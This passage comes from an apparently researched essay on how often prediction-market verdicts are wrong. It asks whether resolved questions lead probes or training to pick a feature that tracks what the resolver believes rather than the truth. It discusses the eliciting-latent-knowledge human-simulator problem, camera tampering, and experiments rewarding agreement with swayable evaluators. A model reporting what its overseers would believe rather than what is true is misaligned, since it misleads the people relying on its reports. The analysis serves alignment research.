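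Mahrous also compared each disputed market with undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional grade level of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with a clause on edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, probably because people write such clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with such a clause, those whose clauses covered more possibilities had fewer disputes.

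This supports the earlier doubt about Wen and colleagues' conclusion that clear wording is not decisive. Wording affects the odds of a dispute, but it is little use for predicting individual disputes. The 5% of markets that Mahrous' model rated riskiest accounted for 27% of the disputes, but about 98% of those markets were never disputed.

Metaculus' 8% is much higher than any figure for Polymarket mainly because it measures something different, the share of questions left without an answer. Polymarket settled 99.6% of its markets as Yes or No, including the one on the suit. If Metaculus' figure includes conditional questions whose condition never came true, part of it does not reflect faulty questions.

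Bosse and colleagues present their 3.9% as evidence that their system writes better questions than Metaculus. The comparison is encouraging but weak evidence. After the same small-sample adjustment they made to their error rate, the plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus' 8%. Their questions also ran for less than three months, so sources had little time to disappear.

### Why these figures are not error rates

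Disputes often prevent errors. Of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues examined, 54% ended in "too early", which means the challenge stopped a premature answer from becoming final. Another 25% ended in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". In part of their analysis, Jia and colleagues call disputed markets "wrong-case markets". The term is misleading because they define the group by whether a market was disputed and do not check whether any of the outcomes were wrong.

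Some disputes do end badly, as the minerals market probably did. Liu and colleagues also looked for markets in which an attack on the vote could be profitable. They found that in 24 of 3,029 challenged markets, the open bets were worth more than the tokens needed to control the vote, but they do not show that anyone exploited this.

Wrong verdicts can also pass without a dispute if nobody notices them in the short time allowed for a challenge. The median market in Mahrous' sample had $3,542 of trading in total, and almost a third never reached $1,000, so many markets may have nobody watching when the proposal arrives. Disputed markets made up 0.31% of markets with a log but 8.6% of their trading volume. This may be partly because a long dispute attracts trading, as it did in the suit market. But people also have more reason to check an answer when they have money on it, so errors in small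 markets would be the least likely to be found.

Undisputed markets matter more for the overall error rate because there are so many more of them. The overall rate is *d* *e*₁ + (1 − *d*) *e*₂, where *d* is the share of markets with a dispute, *e*₁ is the error rate among those markets and *e*₂ is the error rate among the rest. With *d* at 0.31%, disputed markets would add only 0.06 percentage points even if a fifth of them were resolved wrongly. An error rate of just 0.1% among undisputed markets would add 0.1 points. Counting disputes more carefully would not help estimate *e*₂.

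Annulments are no better as a measure of error, because an annulled question produces no false label. A platform that annuls often may have more reliable labels than one that resolves every question. Kalshi has no comparable figure of either kind. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026), a comparison of Kalshi and Polymarket, notes that public records do not disclose all internal review and escalation.

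### The missing audit

To measure the error rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of undisputed verdicts, judge each question from its criteria and the evidence without seeing the verdict, and count the differences. No such audit of Polymarket, Kalshi or Metaculus appears to have been published.

The closest thing to a measured error rate comes from Fan and colleagues, whose dates for geopolitical events reproduced Polymarket's verdict in 345 of 351 markets. Their method could hardly have detected a market that wrongly resolved Yes, so the true error rate could be higher than the 1.7% of markets where the two disagreed. They took events behind markets that had resolved Yes, told an AI agent that each event had resolved those markets, and asked it when the event first became public. They discarded 47 of 256 events because the searches disagreed on the time or because the time failed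 a check, for example by falling after the market's deadline. A market that had wrongly resolved Yes could easily have been among those behind the discarded events. They also left out events that depended on official statements or the Institute for the Study of War's maps, the kinds of source behind the minerals and Myrnohrad disputes.

Jia and colleagues could have run a better check, at least for sport. They matched 3,901 basketball markets to results from an outside sports database, and their own records contain the oracle's settlements. They used the results to test how accurate the prices were, but did not report how often the settlements agreed with the results. Errors are probably rare in these markets, since it is easy to tell who won a basketball game, but the error rate would at least give a lower limit for harder subjects.

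The only proper audit is of an AI resolver. An expert checked 100 verdicts for Bosse and colleagues and found four errors that nobody had disputed. Without this check, the errors would have stayed in the data. The result cannot be applied to exchanges, where people with money at stake may catch mistakes that an AI system misses or cause new ones.

A sample of 100 would be too small to audit an exchange. If 0.5% of the exchange's undisputed verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 61% of the time. An auditor who checked 1,000 verdicts and found no errors could be fairly confident that the true error rate was below 0.3%. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues report, checking 1,000 verdicts would take one person about 217 hours, or between five and six weeks of work. The auditor would also need a third category besides right and wrong, for questions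 like the one about the suit.

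## Whether such outcomes favour resolver belief over truth

Nobody knows how often undisputed verdicts are wrong, but even a very low error rate could matter to researchers who use resolved questions to choose between a feature inside a model that tracks the truth and one that tracks what the resolver believes. The two features fit a label equally well unless the verdict is wrong, so a few wrong verdicts can outweigh many correct ones.

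### How the three candidates fit the labels

Suppose researchers find a truth feature, a current-belief feature and a resolver feature in a model but don't know which is which. They record each feature's output on a batch of open questions, wait for the verdicts, and keep the feature whose outputs best match those verdicts. The table shows the result if the truth feature's outputs match every event and the resolver feature's outputs match every verdict.

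| What happens | Truth feature | Current-belief feature | Resolver feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect the outcome, and the verdict matches it | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The outcome surprises people, and the verdict matches it | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| People expect the outcome, and the verdict contradicts it | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| The outcome surprises people, and the verdict contradicts it | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |

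Strategy's Bitcoin sale belongs in the last row. Traders thought a sale unlikely until the company disclosed it, so a feature that copied their estimates would have matched the No verdict. A feature that predicted how UMA's voters would decide would also have matched it, and only one that tracked whether the sale happened would have failed to match.

Surprises that the resolver reports correctly contradict what people believed beforehand, and in some subjects they are common. Fan and colleagues checked Polymarket's prices one day before the first reports of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events. The prices correctly predicted only 56% of these events, but all 51 of the central-bank decisions used for comparison. A feature that copied the market would have been wrong about the other 44% of the geopolitical events. These figures cover only events that happened. Most low prices turn out to be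 right, since 74% of Polymarket's settled Yes/No markets resolved No.

Related questions also make surprises look more numerous than they are. A week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, 25 markets were open on whether a strike would happen by various dates. Eighteen resolved Yes because of the strike, but only eight of those had been priced above 50 cents. The other ten labels contradicted the prevailing belief, but they all came from one event, so a feature that matched the date by luck would have fit all ten.

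The resolver feature matches the label in every row because the labels are the verdicts. It keeps this advantage on average even when the model is uncertain. If, given the information available to the model, the event has probability *e* and a Yes verdict has probability *v*, the resolver feature gives *v* and the truth feature gives *e*. Under the logarithmic score, the resolver feature then does better by an average of *v* ln(*v*/*e*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *e*)). This difference is zero if *v* = *e* and positive otherwise, although the truth feature can still score better in a particular batch by luck. For the forecaster in the first section, who was 90% sure of an event and 72% sure of a Yes verdict, the average difference is about 0.13 points per question.

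### Three labels in a thousand

Suppose the batch contains 1,000 questions. In three of them the verdict contradicts what happened, and in the other 997 the truth feature, the resolver feature and the label all agree. Because labels can be wrong, the researchers assume that each label has a 2% chance of differing from the right feature's answer.

These labels have probability 0.98⁹⁹⁷ × 0.02³ if the truth feature is the right one, and 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ if the resolver feature is. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio of (0.98/0.02)³, so the data favour the resolver feature by about 118,000 to 1.

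| Treatment of the three questions | Likelihood ratio for the resolver feature | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the others | (0.98/0.02)³ ≈ 118,000 | 16.8 |
| Flagged as disputed, with a 50% error rate for the truth feature | (0.98/0.5)³ ≈ 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Dropped | 1 | 0 |

The 997 clear questions make up nearly all the data, but they cancel out of the ratio, so they give the truth feature no advantage. Another 100,000 like them would also cancel out.

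The assumed error rate hardly affects which feature the labels favour. At 10% the ratio is still 729 to 1, and at 0.3%, the actual share of wrong verdicts in the example, it is about 37 million to 1. The labels in this example supply almost 17 bits in favour of the wrong feature, far more than the one to three bits Burns expected to need.

A built-in preference for the truth feature could offset this. The resolver feature may be more complicated, because the model has to infer what happened and then how somebody will judge it. If a search for simple features penalises that complication by more than 17 bits, it will still select the truth feature. But the penalty stays the same as the data grow, while the evidence for the resolver feature increases. At the same rate, 10,000 questions would contain 30 wrong verdicts, which would provide about 168 bits of evidence.

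Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that a training method that prefers the honest reporter when the data are perfect should still prefer it when a few labels are wrong. If 10,000 examples were enough to train that reporter, they argue, the method could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Three wrong verdicts in 1,000 is 30 times the 1-in-10,000 rate.

Now suppose traders disputed the three questions and the researchers flag them. They give the truth feature a 50% error rate on flagged questions, so the label carries no information about the event. The resolver feature keeps its 2% error rate because it predicts the verdict, disputed or not. The ratio falls to about 7.5 to 1.

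A drawback of this treatment is that, with these rates, every flagged question favours the resolver feature by 1.96 to 1, even if the verdict was right. If traders disputed ten questions and the verdict was wrong in only three, the combined ratio would be 1.96¹⁰, or about 840 to 1.

Dropping the flagged questions avoids this and leaves the two features tied. Even with perfect labels, the truth feature can only tie, so something other than the labels has to decide between them. Dropping disputed questions also fails if some wrong verdicts went undisputed, as all four errors in Bosse and colleagues' sample did. One such error left in the data restores a ratio of 49 to 1 in favour of resolver belief.

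Vague questions also need to be excluded, even though they have no true answer for the verdict to contradict. In the market on whether Zelensky wore a suit, a truth feature that reflected the vagueness would be near 50%, while a good resolver feature would be close to No. The No label would then favour the resolver feature by about two to one, even if nobody made a mistake.

### Whether a model could predict the wrong verdicts

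The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that the resolver feature identifies all three wrong verdicts in advance. Suppose instead that it reflects only the overall error rate of 0.3%. If the truth feature assigns an event a probability of 90%, the resolver feature then assigns a Yes verdict 89.76%. By the formula above, its average gain is about 0.00003 points per question, or 0.03 over the whole batch. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.03 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

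The result is very different if the resolver feature can pick out the three questions. Suppose that on each one it assigns 90% probability to the verdict, while the truth feature assigns 90% to the opposite outcome. The likelihood ratio then favours the resolver feature by 9³, or 729 to 1. Random slips by a moderator are therefore fairly harmless. The dangerous errors follow a pattern that a model could learn, such as a rule that treats silence as No, or voters who have never rejected a clarification.

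A model may not represent any particular resolver. Burns thought that a model would rarely need to track what Bill Gates would call true, and it seems to have even less reason to track what a committee at Kalshi would. But models do seem to represent the beliefs of people who appear in a text. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to estimate whether a statement was true from a given character's point of view.

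*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises results from stories such as one in which a character puts chocolate in a cupboard and someone else moves it while he is away. Probes could detect, in the model's activations, both where the character thought the chocolate was and where it really was. Changing the activations along the directions the probes had found also changed the model's answers, which suggests that the model was using this information.

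Both models in these experiments were small, so a model does not need to be especially capable to keep two points of view apart. But the stories introduced the character, and a forecasting question usually gives only the criteria and sources. A more plausible resolver feature would track what a reasonable official in general would conclude from the available reports. Such a feature would help a model predict text about courts, referees and examiners as well as prediction markets, and it would match many of the wrong verdicts that result from missing evidence.

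Training on resolved questions could also lead a model to develop such a feature. In the training Turtel and colleagues describe, for example, a model would earn more reward if it learned how Gemini tends to resolve questions.

### The altered map and the hacked camera

The false Russian advance on the map of Myrnohrad resembles the hacked camera in the diamond example, because in both cases somebody misleads an honest observer by changing what the observer sees. The direct translator corresponds to a truth feature, and the human simulator corresponds to a resolver feature.

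The two cases differ in how much information the model could have had beforehand. The vault's predictor must represent the tampering in some way, because it correctly predicts what the camera will show. Hardly anyone seems to have expected the edit to the map, since Yes cost almost nothing. A forecasting model would probably have predicted both that Russia would not take the intersection and that the market would pay No. Its truth feature and resolver feature would then have matched the label equally badly, so the question would not have favoured either.

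Tampering would favour the resolver feature if it became predictable, for example if maps often changed on nights when large bets were due to be settled. It would also favour this feature if the AI system being studied could alter the source itself, since the system might then know about the change in advance.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding more cameras and sensors to the vault so that an intruder would have to fool all of them. They think this is sensible but may fail against a sophisticated enough plan. A market could similarly require two independent maps or news reports. That might well have prevented the false Myrnohrad verdict, but it would help less against a false story that several outlets copied.

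A false source can also mislead the model directly. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) added one fabricated news article to the evidence for each of 489 forecasting questions. On 81.2% of the questions, the model changed its forecast to fit the article and openly cited it. A truth feature tracks what the model represents as true, so a forgery like this could shift the feature as well as the label, and better labels would not fix the shift in the feature.

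### What probes have found so far

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that the original label-free search can't recognise truth by its consistency alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined the quantity that Contrast-Consistent Search minimises. If a probe gives probability *p*₊ to the Yes version of a question and *p*₋ to the No version, the loss is

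[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Suppose *h* is any property that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h*, both terms are zero, which is the lowest possible loss. A feature that tracks what the resolver believes can therefore reach this minimum as easily as one that tracks the truth.

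The proof shows such probes can exist, but not that a search will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They ended each prompt about a film review with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Label-free methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative, and many of the probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copied, and assigned her a random opinion of each review. The methods learned Alice's opinion regardless of the review's content. When the prompt described her views only in general terms, almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes still learned her opinion of the texts those views covered.

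Alice resembles a resolver in that others accept her answers, right or wrong. But the clearest results came when prompts stated her opinion outright, which made it much more prominent than a verdict that nobody has given yet. The models are also old now.

The more recent *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also tested methods that use labels, including probes trained on easy, labelled statements and then applied to harder ones. A plan based on resolved questions would work in much the same way, with training on checkable events and then use on questions that nobody can check.

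When a prompt for a maths problem stated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation had a smaller effect. The study also used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, every method except certain combinations of many probes gave answers that matched the political labels better than the correctness labels.

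This result shows that a method can find a politically loaded feature instead of correctness. It is weaker evidence about truth itself, because LIAR's correctness labels are the verdicts of PolitiFact's fact-checkers. A method that scored well on them might have found the truth or only what PolitiFact would probably decide. The benchmark cannot distinguish these two possibilities, for the same reason that resolved questions cannot.

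Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political value judgments, which have no objectively correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the value judgments as on the maths, though ideally a probe would give the value judgments scores in the middle. A supposed truth feature might therefore give a confident answer on whether Zelensky wore a suit, and researchers could not identify vague questions by looking for scores near 50%.

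Some evidence suggests that belief and truth are separate inside models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared false statements that people in a historical figure's time would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light waves, with false statements they would have rejected. A probe told the two apart with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction in the model's activations was almost completely unrelated to that of a truth probe, with a similarity of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

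So a model can represent what a group of people believed separately from what the truth probe measures. But the truth probe was trained on statements where truth and present-day opinion agree, so it could be measuring current belief instead. The experiment separates past belief from present belief more clearly than it separates belief from truth. Questions about future events could help separate belief from truth, because their outcomes sometimes contradict what everyone now believes.

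### The nearest test on resolved questions

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on resolved forecasting questions that Chandak and colleagues had built from news articles. Each probe used a model's activations to estimate whether the model's answer would turn out to be correct.

The best-calibrated probes came closer to actual success rates than the models' own stated confidence did. For the main model, the average gap was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for stated confidence. For a second model, which had no special training in forecasting, the gaps were 5.4 and 28.7 points. The main probe was no better than stated confidence at ranking answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, both rated the correct one higher about 76% of the time.

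These results show that a model's activations contain useful information about how its forecasts will be marked, but not which feature supplies that information. A language model marked an answer correct if it judged that the answer matched the dataset's. A probe that predicted the event would have produced almost the same results as one that predicted the marking.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a probe follows the event or the verdict when the two differ on a resolved question. Researchers could adapt Sturgeon and colleagues' design, which kept truth fixed while belief varied. They would collect pairs of similar events that both happened, one resolved Yes and the other No, and check whether a probe trained on undisputed questions gives similar outputs for both. They would first need an audit to find enough wrong verdicts.

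Such a test would also need good probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for truth work reliably mainly when the model recalls a fact, and often fail when it must work out intermediate results, as forecasts usually require. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that common methods do not give a reliable truth direction that carries over to other settings. They also found a third signal, distinct from those for true and false, which could in principle help identify vague questions.

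Three wrong verdicts in 1,000 are hard to notice with imperfect probes. Suppose a probe for the truth feature and another for the resolver feature each make unrelated errors on 5% of questions. Their error counts will then typically differ by about ten through chance alone, which hides a real difference of three. The resolver probe might still score better, but mostly by luck.

This protection disappears with more data. With about 42,000 questions, the real difference would be twice the typical chance difference, and Chandak and colleagues' training set already has 52,183. Better probes would also reveal the difference with fewer questions, so improving the method but not the labels could make it more likely to select the resolver feature.

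### Ways to separate truth from verdict

Researchers could use only outcomes that an instrument records, such as temperatures or prices. Nobody would then have to decide whether a jacket counts as a suit, and if the question asks about the reading itself, the verdict should rarely differ from the event. A sensor could still be faulty, or the reading could come from the wrong station, but the truth and resolver features should fit these outcomes about equally well. However, the feature must later work on quite different questions, such as whether a program written by an AI system contains a hidden flaw, and success on instrument readings is weak evidence that it will.

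Independent re-resolution would cover more subjects, especially if the checker records separately whether the event happened and what the criteria imply. Of the 1,000 questions in the example, the researchers would need to audit only those on which their candidate features disagree. If those are the three wrong verdicts, the audit would take about 39 minutes at Bosse and colleagues' average of 13 minutes per question.

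Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest handling labelling errors by finding the few examples that most influence which reporter the training produces, then either labelling them more carefully or throwing them out. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human's answer might be wrong. It would not matter if the critic often left people unsure, as long as enough confident answers remained.

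Researchers should not drop a forecasting question's outcome just because it is surprising. Real surprises are the evidence against the current-belief feature, so filtering them out would make that feature a plausible candidate again. A dispute, a late clarification or disagreement among resolvers is a better reason to recheck an outcome. The person who rechecks it is still another resolver, who can correct an overlooked news report or a misread rule but cannot uncover spying that stayed secret.

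Rewording the questions could remove the penalty on truth without identifying the wrong verdicts. A researcher would change "Strategy sells Bitcoin by 31 May" to "Polymarket declares that Strategy sold Bitcoin by 31 May". The verdict of No is a false label for the first statement but a true one for the second. If every training question is about what the resolver declares, a truth feature fits all the labels, including those from wrong verdicts, and so does as well as the resolver feature.

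The original wording can then help break the tie, and it needs no label. Suppose a model had worked out in late May that Strategy was selling Bitcoin, and also expected the market to pay No:

| | "Strategy sells Bitcoin by 31 May" | "Polymarket declares that Strategy sold Bitcoin by 31 May" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth feature | Yes | No |
| Resolver feature | No | No |
| Current-belief feature, before the disclosure | No | No |

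Only the truth feature gives different answers to the two statements. After the disclosure and Polymarket's clarification, the current-belief feature would do so too, because by then everyone knew about both the sale and the likely verdict. The test is therefore most useful when combined with surprising events, which count against current belief. Researchers would also have to check that a feature wasn't just reacting to the word "declares", for instance by testing pairs of statements in which the event and the verdict are certain to agree.

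In the closest experiment to this idea, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), a small model was trained to check one-digit sums and rewarded, to varying degrees, for agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the prompts described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a case that had not appeared in training.

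The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after the same training without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to improve, so the method is unreliable. In forecasting, a prompt could name the actual resolver during training and later describe one with complete information. The model might then predict the truth, or it might predict what an official with slightly better sources would decide. Results on one-digit sums can't show which it would do, because the right answers are easy to find.

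Recording separate dates for the event and the verdict would help researchers avoid training on forecasts of the verdict alone. A market often stays open after the event, as the suit market did, and forecasts made in that period are mainly about what the resolver will decide. Researchers could discard every forecast made after the news was out if they had dates like those Fan and colleagues took from the first public reports.

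The first report can also come later than the event, as it did with Strategy's sale, so ideally the data would include the dates of the event, the first report and the verdict. A dataset with only the verdict date and the label No would not show that a sale had happened.
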